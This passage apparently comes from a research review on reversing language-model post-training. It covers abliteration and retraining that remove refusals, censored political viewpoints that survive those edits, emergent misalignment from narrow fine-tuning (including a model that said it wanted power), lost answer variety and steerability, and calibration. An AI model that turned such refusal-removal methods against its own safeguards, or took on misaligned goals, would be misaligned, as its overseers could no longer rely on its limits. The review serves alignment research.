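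The position itself survived, though. The probability that Qwen affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic fell from 90% to 80% in English and from 100% to 98% in Simplified Chinese after abliteration. The original model refused 23 of 27 prompts about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The abliterated copy refused none, but it still used official terms such as "political turmoil" as if they were neutral. Abliteration therefore removed the refusals and part of the scripted messaging but left most of the viewpoint. *Refusal Steering* (2025) gives a counterexample, though it is only one answer. Another Qwen model, with its refusals suppressed, gave a balanced account of what young Chinese people think of their political system.

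A viewpoint that survives may come from pretraining rather than from the assistant, in which case undoing post-training wouldn't remove it. Ko found that an unedited model from the American company NVIDIA affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic with a probability of 91% in Simplified characters, 6% in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan, and 3% in English. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, those in Simplified characters that mentioned Taiwan used Beijing's framing 3.7 times as often as those in Traditional characters. A model trained on such text could learn Beijing's framing along with the Simplified script. But NVIDIA also used post-training data generated by Chinese developers' models, so the source remains uncertain. Propaganda has reached other developers' data. A paper in Nature, which Fortune (2026) describes, found that several Claude and GPT models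 could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%.

Fine-tuning alone can also introduce the viewpoint. DeepSeek made one version of its R1 reasoning model by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, an American model. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of this version, which often refused to discuss topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Nearly all its refusals came after an empty reasoning section, and so did some longer answers that matched official positions. In this model, at least, the refusals and the viewpoint seem to be part of the same learned behaviour.

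The surviving viewpoint is also easy to override. Four sentences in a system prompt that described Taiwan as a sovereign state and told the model not to present Beijing's claims as fact raised the abliterated Qwen's score to between +0.93 and +0.97. Ko points out that the prompt more or less supplies the answers. Even so, whether the viewpoint counts as deep depends on the test, since it survived a change to the weights but not a short prompt.

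### What retraining did to DeepSeek R1

In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity set out to change R1's political views, which abliteration never aimed to do. The company retrained the model to answer questions it had evaded. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that the retraining used 40,000 prompts in several languages, covering about 300 censored topics. According to Perplexity's model page, *r1-1776*, the resulting model, R1 1776, remained on par with the original in maths and reasoning.

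Informal outside tests of an early release showed that the retraining was incomplete. China Media Project (2025) found that a free version of the model handled most contentious topics with more nuance in English, but its answers in Chinese had hardly changed. When asked in Chinese about Taiwan, it still called the island an inalienable part of China since ancient times, and it described reports of abuses in Xinjiang as false accusations.

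Rager and colleagues audited a 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 with a method that searches for topics a model refuses, instead of using a fixed list. The full-precision version showed little sign of censorship, but refusals in line with the Party's positions came back in a quantized copy, which stores each weight in only 8 bits to save memory. Quantization adds small rounding errors, and random errors alone would be unlikely to produce refusals on exactly those topics. The likelier explanation is that retraining had suppressed the old behaviour without erasing it, which suggests that the original developer's training went deeper than the retraining meant to correct it.

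Language seems to matter more for viewpoints than for refusals. Khursheed and colleagues used only English to train their Qwen models for compliance, but the models also refused less in Chinese. Answers from the Party's viewpoint became less common only in some cases. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship can be changed but not cleanly removed, and the audits support that.

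### Names and makers

Asking a model its name is a poor test of whether its old identity survives, because many models get their name wrong even when no one has tried to change their character.

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) listed 14 open models that misidentified themselves. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini claimed to be GPT-4, Alibaba's Qwen2 7B named DeepMind as its maker, and a fine-tuned version of Mistral's Mixtral claimed to be ChatGPT. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that misstated their maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The most likely cause is training text that contains many answers from those companies' models.

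Developers can prevent this. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, even though the researchers had suggested a wrong one.

A model can also keep naming its developer after an edit removes its refusals. When asked in Chinese whether it supports Taiwan's independence, the NVIDIA model in Ko's study mostly answered with one irrelevant sentence about being a language model trained by NVIDIA researchers. The abliterated copy did the same. The sentence almost certainly comes from NVIDIA's own post-training, since it names the company.

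A model's name is therefore more like a fact than a trait. Training text can change it incidentally, and otherwise it stays. The fine-tuned Mixtral called itself ChatGPT, but that didn't give it OpenAI's values. Maiya and colleagues' relaxed Llama took on a new manner but still mentioned Meta. A group that trains new values into a model will also want to correct its name, but a corrected name isn't evidence that the values have changed.

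### When the answer keeps changing

A model can also lose its name without acquiring another. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on the kind of narrow data that causes emergent misalignment, such as bad medical advice. They asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times, counted the answers that correctly named the model or its developer, and grouped the answers by meaning. The original models' answers formed one or two groups. After fine-tuning, most models named themselves correctly less often, and some gave dozens of distinct answers.

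GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was the exception, because its self-description stayed accurate and consistent until the researchers asked it to reply as a Python string. Like nearly all the fine-tuned models, it also lost most of its ability to tell its own summaries from another model's.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, got a different result with the same model and data. Their GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers to a similar question. The words "Describe yourself", which were added to the question, may have drawn out more contradictions, or the training runs may have differed. One set of self-descriptions is therefore weak evidence that an identity is intact.

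Tagade and colleagues also tested whether a disturbed identity causes misalignment or merely accompanies it. Emergent misalignment got worse when they trained two models to recognize their own summaries using randomly assigned answers. Training on the right answers cut GPT-4.1's average misalignment score from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. But training on correct financial advice or general knowledge worked just as well, so this improvement doesn't show that a disturbed identity caused the misalignment. The result with random answers is better evidence, although training a model to give arbitrary answers might also damage it in other ways.

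### A surviving character or a damaged model

Contradictions like these suggest another explanation. Perhaps the model is just damaged and produces fragments of the assistant's behavior mixed with other behavior, without the old character underneath.

Graham and colleagues tested consistency with 175 questions to which a consistent agent should have a settled answer, such as whether it's fine to drive after four beers. They sampled each model 20 times per question, and another model grouped the answers into incompatible positions. They measured the spread as the entropy across those positions, which is zero when all the answers agree. Unmodified models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06. The model trained on insecure code scored 0.89, which is equivalent to about 2.4 equally common positions on every question.

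That model's score on grade-school maths also fell from 94% to 78%, so some of its confusion may be a general loss of ability. But models trained on politically slanted answers about economics lost no maths ability and still contradicted themselves more than the original model did. Mixing harmless data into their training restored them to normal in the few cases tried.

Costa and Vicente found that even harmless fine-tuning made models less consistent. Their measure of how steadily a model answers the same question in the same role fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, and by 60% after training on secure code. After secure code, the unstable answers mostly moved by a single point on the scale. After insecure code, they more often moved by two or more, which amounts to a different answer. Consistency fell even though none of the models lost a detectable amount of general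 knowledge. This makes Khursheed and colleagues' harmless control less reassuring, because they tested it for compliance and misalignment and could have missed a loss of consistency.

The damaged-model reading explains Jinx well but not Sonnet 4.5, whose leftover refusals and regret all reflect its old values. Random damage would also be unlikely to leave the abliterated Qwen siding with Beijing in 96.5% of its answers. Some mixture is plausible even within one model. When asked about hidden goals, Graham and colleagues' insecure-code model sometimes said it wanted power and sometimes claimed to break rules for noble reasons. They suspect the excuses come from the original model's harmless tendencies, which are still active but now mixed with malicious ones.

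If the old character survived intact but could no longer refuse, the model might show signs of internal conflict. Khursheed and colleagues looked for these signs in their versions of Qwen3 30B using probes, simple detectors trained to find a particular emotion in a model's activations. The probes for guilt and desperation activated more on harmful answers than on harmless ones, but generally less than the probe for calm, so the internal state roughly matched the calm text. This is some evidence against an intact assistant that objects in silence, although probes trained on emotional short stories may not detect moral disapproval.

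On balance, the old values survive more in a model's stated values than in its behavior, with political viewpoints as the main exception. Graham and colleagues' method could test this further. If the original character survives, the model should disown its harmful answers nearly every time, while a damaged model should do so only some of the time. They applied the method to narrow fine-tunes, not to helpful-only models.

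Stripping out the refusals first looks like a bad way to start value re-specification. It leaves opinions the group may not want, and it can remove warmth and the ability to refuse on instruction, which the group may want to keep. Later training can also make the model more misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 7% before any further fine-tuning, and that training on some harmless human-written datasets raised the score to as much as three times that level.

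## Whether lost variety and steerability can be recovered

Most of the helpful-only models that Khursheed, Sosis and Roger tested kept complying even when a system prompt told them to refuse. They had lost some steerability, which is the ability to adopt a stated perspective when instructed. Ordinary post-training can also reduce steerability, and it tends to make a model's answers less varied.

The loss of variety and steerability affects which model a group should start from if it wants to change a model's values. An instruct model may still contain its base model's answers and views but rarely use them, in which case a little training should bring them back. If they are gone, the group needs to start from the base model.

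### Why preference training narrows answers

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write the goal of RLHF as

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) · KL( π ‖ π_base )

where π is the model in training, π_base is the model it started from, and r(x, y) is the reward for giving answer y to prompt x. The KL term penalizes drift from π_base, and a larger β weakens this penalty, so the reward counts for more. DPO pursues the same goal.

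If training could set the probability of every answer freely, the best solution for each prompt would be

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solution multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(β × reward) and then rescales.

Suppose a base model expresses each of two views half the time, and one view receives 0.1 more reward. With β at 10, the odds of the favoured view rise by a factor of exp(1), or about 2.7, so the split becomes about 73% to 27%. With β at 50, the factor is exp(5), or about 148, and the split becomes 99.3% to 0.7%. Someone who asked the model with β at 50 the same question 100 times would have about an even chance of never seeing the minority view.

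A narrow majority among raters is enough to produce such a gap. If raters prefer one view 55% of the time and the reward model fits this exactly, the gap is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. A β of 1 would reproduce the 55% majority, but a β of 10 would raise it to 88%. Raters' tastes may add to the effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites research in which people favoured more conventional answers even when the alternatives were equally correct.

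SFT has no β, and its effect on variety depends on how varied the example answers are.

According to its formula, preference training only reweights views. Any answer the base model could give keeps some probability, however small, and an equal reward in the opposite direction would restore the original split exactly. But the formula describes an ideal model that can adjust its answers to each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training might damage something it needs to express the minority view, such as the ability to tell which answer fits that view. Experiments are needed to find out whether the lost answers can be recovered.

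### Less random and less original

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions, one from Meta and three from stages of Ai2's Tülu 3. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and Meta's gave it most of the time. The base models favoured 7 only slightly. By a standard measure, the post-trained versions' answers were roughly ten times further from an even spread than the base models'.

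Losing variety can make a model worse at games that reward unpredictability. In West and Potts's version of hide-and-seek, the model picked a hiding place each round, and an opponent who could see its probabilities searched the most likely place. A player who hid at random would win about 86% of rounds. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 75.5%, the version after Tülu's SFT won 53.1%, and Meta's instruct model won 31.0%.

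West and Potts also held four small poetry contests with human judges. Base-model poems won every contest for originality and none for pleasantness. The judges' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If raters elsewhere have similar tastes, preference optimization will reward pleasant poems and make original ones less likely.

A base model's variety includes a lot of bad answers, so not all of it is worth recovering. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, sampled ten answers per prompt from the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 8B. The base model gave 8.13 distinct answers on average and the instruct model 2.58, but a reward model scored the base model's answers at 1.28 for quality and the instruct model's at 7.62.

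### Do all models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different companies' models also converge on the same ideas. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real user messages and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They compared the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

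In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply that answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers with clearly different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for shared topic and format. It is unclear how much of that convergence is unusual, because neither team collected human answers for comparison.

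They also disagree about the study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues described the answers to "Write a metaphor about time" as two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers and found a river in 80.5% of them, along with 36 less common comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Many of the rare ones came from five models that sometimes listed several options.

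This pattern is encouraging for recovery because the rarer ideas appear without special prompting. But the *Artificial Hivemind* results are mainly about finished assistants, so we can't determine from them how much of the convergence comes from post-training.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could separate the effects of the post-training stages because Ai2 released checkpoints from each stage for Olmo 3 7B. The model has three post-trained lines. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base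 model's variety.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT and DPO had quite different effects in the two main lines, which suggests that the training data matters at least as much as the method. Think's SFT answers came from only two models. Ai2 started Instruct's SFT from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost most of its variety, and used answers from a broader set of sources. Instruct regained a median of 40% of what Think had lost. Nobody designed that step to restore variety, so ordinary fine-tuning on broader data can apparently undo part of the loss.

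RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety, but in creative writing a judge model preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. Think and Instruct lost 63% of their variety on the same task, and the judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time.

Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one set of programming problems. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so most of the variety lost there was among correct answers.

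Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is used can't fix the problem on their own. Their main evidence is that switching off Think's written reasoning made its answers less accurate but no more varied. This is fairly weak evidence, because there is little reason to expect less reasoning to produce more ideas. Prompts that ask for variety are a more plausible fix.

Larger models also seem to lose more variety in post-training. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models of up to about 70 billion parameters for stories that begin "Once upon a time", and labelled each story's genre, location, main character and other features. Stories from base models became more varied with model size, while those from instruct models mostly became less varied. Springer and colleagues suggest that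 larger models fit the narrow post-training data more closely. Evidence from small models may therefore understate how much variety large models lose.

### Training a model towards one side

A model can give the same answer every time by default and still change it on request. An assistant might suggest recipes with meat to most people but switch when a user mentions being vegan. Dierking and colleagues therefore distinguish default collapse, in which a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective, from steerability loss, in which it stops following instructions to take another.

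They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. The questions cover six cultural dimensions from the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede:

- acceptance of hierarchy or equal voice
- individualism or collectivism
- clear structure or tolerance of uncertainty
- competition or care
- long-term or short-term goals
- indulgence or restraint

One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Neither answer is wrong, so if a model can't give one of them when asked, its training is a likely cause.

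Dierking and colleagues used SFT to fine-tune 12 copies each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, training each copy towards one side of one dimension. They also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama. They kept all questions about work and family out of the training data.

They tested default answers with a neutral prompt. For steerability, they told the model to answer from one side and then from the other, and counted a question only if it followed both instructions. They also tested recognition, by describing a view and asking which answer expressed it. Again the model had to get both sides right. These are the average results for Llama 3.1:

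| Share of new questions on which the model | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| recognizes both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

One-sided SFT almost eliminated steerability, which had already fallen to 27% after 48 training examples. The results for work and family were nearly the same as for the other topics, so the model had learned to favour a value and not just particular answers.

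The loss was much smaller when the model wrote freely. Dierking and colleagues had another model rate these answers from 1 to 7, where 7 means full agreement with the requested side and 4 is neutral. When they asked for the side opposite to the training, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. Models that picked the wrong option on nearly every question could still argue for the other side, so the 0.9% makes the loss look larger than it was.

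A model can also have a strong default and remain steerable. With DPO, the default lost almost all its variety at every strength of training, but steerability stayed above 80% at the lowest β, 0.5, and fell below 25% only at the highest, 20. Light training could therefore probably give a model new values as a firm default while keeping it open to other views.

As the formula predicts, a larger β made the favoured side more dominant in the RLHF runs. At the highest β, a 75% majority among simulated raters shifted the default to 93%, about as far as a unanimous vote did (92%), and a 55% majority shifted it to 70%. Steerability in free text fell with longer training and, contrary to the formula, models with a small β ended up less steerable than models with the largest. If training only reweighted views, a small β should have reduced steerability the least, so training must also have changed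 something else.

### Can't or won't

A model that doesn't follow an instruction to take the other side might be unable to identify which answer fits that side, or it might be able to identify the answer but still not give it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures.

Most failures were of the "can't" kind. Recognition fell along with steerability, and models rarely followed instructions on questions whose answers they failed to recognize. On a smaller set of questions, the model recognized both answers but still gave the trained one.

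To test the link, Dierking and colleagues took the Llama models that had lost nearly all steerability and trained them only to recognize which answer expresses which view. The training data contained no instructions to adopt a view. Steerability rose from 0.9% to 95%, above its original level, while the models' default answers still matched the view from their earlier training on 90% of questions. In free text, the models also followed instructions slightly better than before any of this training, with an average rating of 6.63 compared with 6.28.

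The repair also needed little data. It used between 219 and 254 questions per dimension, the same ones as the one-sided training. But it had side effects. On average, only 87% of the repaired models' free-text answers were usable, and in one of the 12 runs only 21% were. Another run mostly lost the default it was supposed to keep, which fell to 35%.

It's less clear that recognition is why the repair works. The recognition prompts and the steering prompts have similar wording, and Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that practice on one may simply help with the other. In a second experiment, they repeated the training with survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. One-sided SFT lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so a failure to recognize the answers can't explain the loss. Recognition training still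 raised steerability to 66%.

A more important limit for anyone choosing a starting point is that Dierking and colleagues measured only how much steerability further training removes and how much of that comes back. GPT-4.1 mini had already gone through OpenAI's post-training before the experiment began, and Llama gave the liberal answer to 82% of the political questions before any further training. Any steerability removed by the developers' own post-training was therefore already missing. The repaired model scored 66% on political questions, 20 points above where it began, which suggests that some of that lost steerability can come back too.

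### Asking for more variety

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased the measured variety of answers. A popular method called verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers and their probabilities, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that it works about as well as asking for all the answers. On a set of simple questions with many answers, a plain request for up to 1,000 of them gave 94% coverage with GPT-4o and 97% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so the models still have nearly all the alternatives, at least for simple facts.

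Variety is harder to recover in stories. Springer and colleagues had instruct models either brainstorm ideas before writing or write several stories in a row with an instruction to vary them. With both methods, the stories were still less varied than the base models'.

Anyone with both checkpoints can also combine them. Wang and colleagues had the base and instruct models take turns writing a single answer. In one version, the base model writes the next word when its prediction is uncertain, since many continuations are then plausible, and the instruct model writes the rest. The instruct model can also handle punctuation and formatting. Their best version improved a joint measure of variety and quality by 21.3% over the strongest alternative that needed no training. The method requires running two models at once and works only if the developer released the base model.

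### Fine-tuning in either direction

Skobelev and colleagues question whether mode collapse is a general property of language models at all. They measure it by how often two answers to the same question match. If a model gives answer a with probability q(a), the chance that two of its answers match is

C(q) = Σ q(a)²

and they divide this by the same figure for people. A ratio above 1 means that the model is less varied than people, and a ratio below 1 means that it is more varied. If people split evenly between two views, two of them agree half the time. A model with the 99.3% to 0.7% split agrees with itself 98.7% of the time, for a ratio of about 2.

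One study tested four small instruct models from the Gemma and Qwen families on questions from three large opinion surveys, telling each model which demographic group to answer for. Three of the models had median ratios of 1.61 to 2.92, but the median ratio for the fourth, Qwen3.5 2B, was close to 1. On programming problems, both Qwen models wrote more varied solutions than human programmers, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones.

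Fine-tuning with LoRA on human answers moved ratios toward 1 from both above and below. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. The programming ratios also moved closer to 1 for all four models. However, small datasets could move a ratio further from 1. On one survey, Qwen3.5 2B's ratio rose from near 1 to 2.22 before it recovered, so a group with only a few hundred examples might narrow a model it is trying to broaden.

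Skobelev and colleagues also prove that this correction has to happen if training goes well enough. For a human distribution p and a model q,

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

If fine-tuning brings the divergence down to 0.01, for example, the two chances of a match can differ by at most 0.1.

These results show that SFT doesn't inevitably cause collapse, but they leave open whether a model can regain the variety it lost. The target was the variety of human answers in the training data, not the variety of the base model's answers. The ratio also doesn't measure which answers are more common. If people split 70% to 30% between two answers and a model splits 30% to 70%, the ratio is exactly 1 even though the model favors the minority answer.

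### Rewarding different answers

Reinforcement learning can also make an instruct model's answers more varied if it rewards variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that prompts one model to answer the same question in several numbered roles. Each answer earns a bonus for differing from the closest answer in another role, but only if it also meets a quality threshold, so the model can't earn the bonus with nonsense.

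The researchers trained Qwen3 8B this way and asked it 100 times to name a shade of blue. It named 40 different shades, while the original model named 18. On new open-ended prompts, its answers varied 265% more in meaning than the original's. Its average score on seven tests of general ability also rose by 10.3 points. The variety appears when the prompt assigns a numbered role. Without one, the model behaves much as before, which suits users who want a single good answer but leaves its default answers narrow.

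Dierking and colleagues propose changing the RLHF objective to act on the default itself. The developer chooses a target mix of perspectives, q, and training subtracts a second penalty, weighted by 1/η, for departing from it. In the earlier example, an even target and an η of 10 would keep the minority view at about 30% when β is 50, compared with 0.7% under ordinary RLHF. The share would never fall below about 27%, however large β became. The penalty changes only how often each perspective appears, so the model's preferences among answers within a perspective are the same as under ordinary RLHF.

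In two early tests on a Llama 3 8B model, training shifted the model towards the rewarded side of one cultural dimension and brought another dimension closer to its target mix. These results are promising, but Dierking and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and haven't tested whether a model trained this way stays steerable.

### Matching the base model

Few of these methods have been compared directly with the base model. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for steerability. The researchers showed models a few examples from one source, such as one person's survey answers, and tested how well the models predicted the next one. The released instruct versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B were less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. On ordinary tests of ability, the instruct versions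 used examples about as well as the base models or better. Post-training therefore left the general ability to learn from examples intact, and mainly hurt the models when the examples should have overridden their own expectations.

Sorensen and colleagues then fine-tuned the base models on data from more than 40 sources in which answers naturally vary. On tasks from new sources, the tuned models' accuracy matched the base models' in 10 of 15 comparisons, was higher in 3 and lower in 2. Matching the base is a good result, but it is weak evidence that lost steerability can be recovered, because the training started from the base weights and these models had never lost theirs. The training also included no chat data, so the models aren't assistants.

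Springer and colleagues came closest to an assistant whose answers are as varied as its base model's. They labelled passages of pretraining text with short tags for topic, location, people and so on, and trained models to write the tags before the text. SFT then taught the models how to answer given the tags, but barely changed how they chose the tags. A finished model picks tags with something like the variety of pretraining, then writes a polished answer to fit them.

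At 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between an ordinary SFT model and its base. The resulting model scored 62.3% on a set of standard tests of general ability, against 62.4% for ordinary SFT. At 1 billion parameters, the method closed only about 56% of the gap. The researchers also didn't add preference optimization, which might have reduced variety again.

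The method also has to begin in pretraining. When Springer and colleagues used the tags only in post-training, the 1-billion-parameter model recovered less than a quarter of the lost variety. Few groups can afford to pretrain a model, and no released base model is likely to have been trained with the right tags.

A group that starts from an instruct model can therefore expect to recover most of the steerability that its own training removes, using a few hundred questions per value and some checking for broken answers. It can also make the model's answers much more varied with a few thousand human examples or a suitable reward. But it can't yet expect a finished assistant to have the base model's full range. None of these experiments applied the same repair to both a base model and its instruct version, so it's still unknown how much of that range the group would lose by starting from the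 instruct model.

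## Whether pretrained style and calibration can be restored

Post-training changes a model's writing style and the confidence it assigns to its answers. Researchers have measured how far instruct models shift from their base models on both traits, and have tried to reverse the shift. A modest amount of further training seems to recover much of the base model's style. Whether calibration can be recovered is harder to judge, because most of the successful repairs correct the confidence figure reported with an answer without changing the model itself.

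### Measuring the habits of style

An assistant's most visible habits are using headings, lists and bold type. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of preference data from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The analysis found that raters strongly favoured this formatting.

Other habits are spread across a text's grammar, so no single word or construction reveals them. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) measures them with a method that the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988. The method counts 67 features of grammar and vocabulary and combines those that tend to occur together into six dimensions. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are common in stories, so a text with many of each scores high on the narrative dimension. Another dimension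 runs from involved, conversational writing to dense, informational writing.

The researchers gave 16 models the first 500 words of texts by human writers and compared each continuation with the real one. The base models simply carried on writing. The instruct models tended to treat the text as a task and summarize it or rate it, so they needed an instruction to continue in the same style. For each dimension, a model's score is

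b = (average of real continuation − model's continuation) / (standard error of the difference between the two parts of the human texts)

The denominator is there because human writers drift too. In the English texts, the second part was on average 1.5 points more informational than the first.

Most of the models, nearly all of them assistants, wrote continuations that were more informational and less abstract than the original texts, and that spelled out references the originals left to context. They matched the originals fairly well on the narrative dimension. Some models stayed very close to the original style on every dimension, so an assistant's habits don't always override an instruction to imitate someone else.

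### What the detectors pick up

Commercial detectors of AI-generated text, such as GPTZero and Pangram, are a cruder measure of style, but they reduce it to a single number, the probability that a person wrote a given passage. Both are classifiers trained on large collections of human and machine text.

Xu and colleagues took 256 human-written passages from sources such as news stories, books and encyclopedia articles, and kept only the first sentence of each. Base and instruct versions of two models continued the text from that sentence, and the detectors GPTZero and Pangram scored only the continuations. For Llama 3 8B, GPTZero gave the base model's text an average probability of being human-written of 96.7%, compared with 30.3% for the instruct model's text. Pangram gave them 98.8% and 17.1%. The gaps were similar for Qwen3 8B, and when the opening sentence came from an AI-generated passage.

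The researchers then trained the instruct models further on ordinary educational web pages, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. This recovered much of the lost human-likeness on both detectors and in both model families.

Web pages are mostly written by people, so a model trained on them would pick up a human style even if it had lost the base model's style. The detectors therefore can't show whether that earlier style survived and the training uncovered it. They also may not measure closeness to human writing very well. Xu and colleagues suggest that current detectors respond mainly to the effects of post-training and to the surrounding text. If so, a high score may mean only that a passage lacks an assistant's habits.

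The recovery probably also weakens instruction following. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which continued pretraining made instruct models significantly worse at it. Someone who wants a capable assistant without the usual assistant style would have to restore that skill afterwards, and the example answers used for that could easily bring the style back.

### Turning gpt-oss back into a text predictor

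The best-known attempt to undo all of a model's post-training is gpt-oss-20b-base. Jack Morris, a researcher at Meta and a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, made it in August 2025 from the smaller of the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had released only in post-trained form. According to VentureBeat (2025), Morris reasoned that if most of what the model learned in pretraining is still in its weights, a very small update should restore the pretrained behaviour, an idea close to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

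The update changed about 0.3% of the model's 21 billion parameters, and training it on web text took four days on eight GPUs. The resulting model continued text much as a base model would and no longer reasoned step by step before answering. It also complied with requests that OpenAI's version refuses.

After criticism on social media, Morris clarified that he claimed to have recovered only the base model's distribution "with some error", not its original weights. This means that the new model assigns roughly the same probabilities as the base model would, perhaps with different weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that error without the real base model. Critics of gpt-oss also suspected that OpenAI had trained it heavily on synthetic data. If they are right, the real base model may write less like a web page than Morris's version does, and the update would have added a style that the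 base model never had.

The model also sometimes behaved like a polite chatbot when the prompt was laid out as a dialogue between a human and an assistant. This is weak evidence that the assistant training survived, because any base model that has seen chat transcripts might do the same. VentureBeat reports that the model could still carry out reasoning tasks inside OpenAI's own chat template, with some loss of quality. This is better evidence, because the model is unlikely to have learned to do that from ordinary web pages. The update seems to have changed how the model responds to plain text but left much of the post-training in place when the template is used.

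### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are correct. With N answers in total and n in a given bin,

ECE = Σ (n / N) × | share correct − average confidence |

where the sum runs over the bins. Suppose a model answers 20 questions:

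| Average confidence in bin | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 25 points | 12.5 |
| 75% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 25 points | 7.5 |
| 55% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 20 points | 4.0 |

The ECE is 12.5 + 7.5 + 4.0, or 24%. The model is overconfident in the top two bins and underconfident in the bottom one, and both kinds of error add to the ECE. Comparing the overall averages (81% confidence against 65% correct) would give a gap of only 16 points, because the errors partly cancel.

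A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still answer poorly. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that a model that guesses at random among four options, assigning each a 25% probability, has an ECE of zero.

The result also depends on how confidence is measured. On multiple-choice questions, researchers usually use the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters. For free-form answers, they can average the token probabilities, sample many answers and see how often they agree, or ask the model to state a percentage. These methods can give quite different figures for the same model.

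### Before and after post-training

The classic example of post-training worsening calibration is in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.7% before post-training to 7.4% after it.

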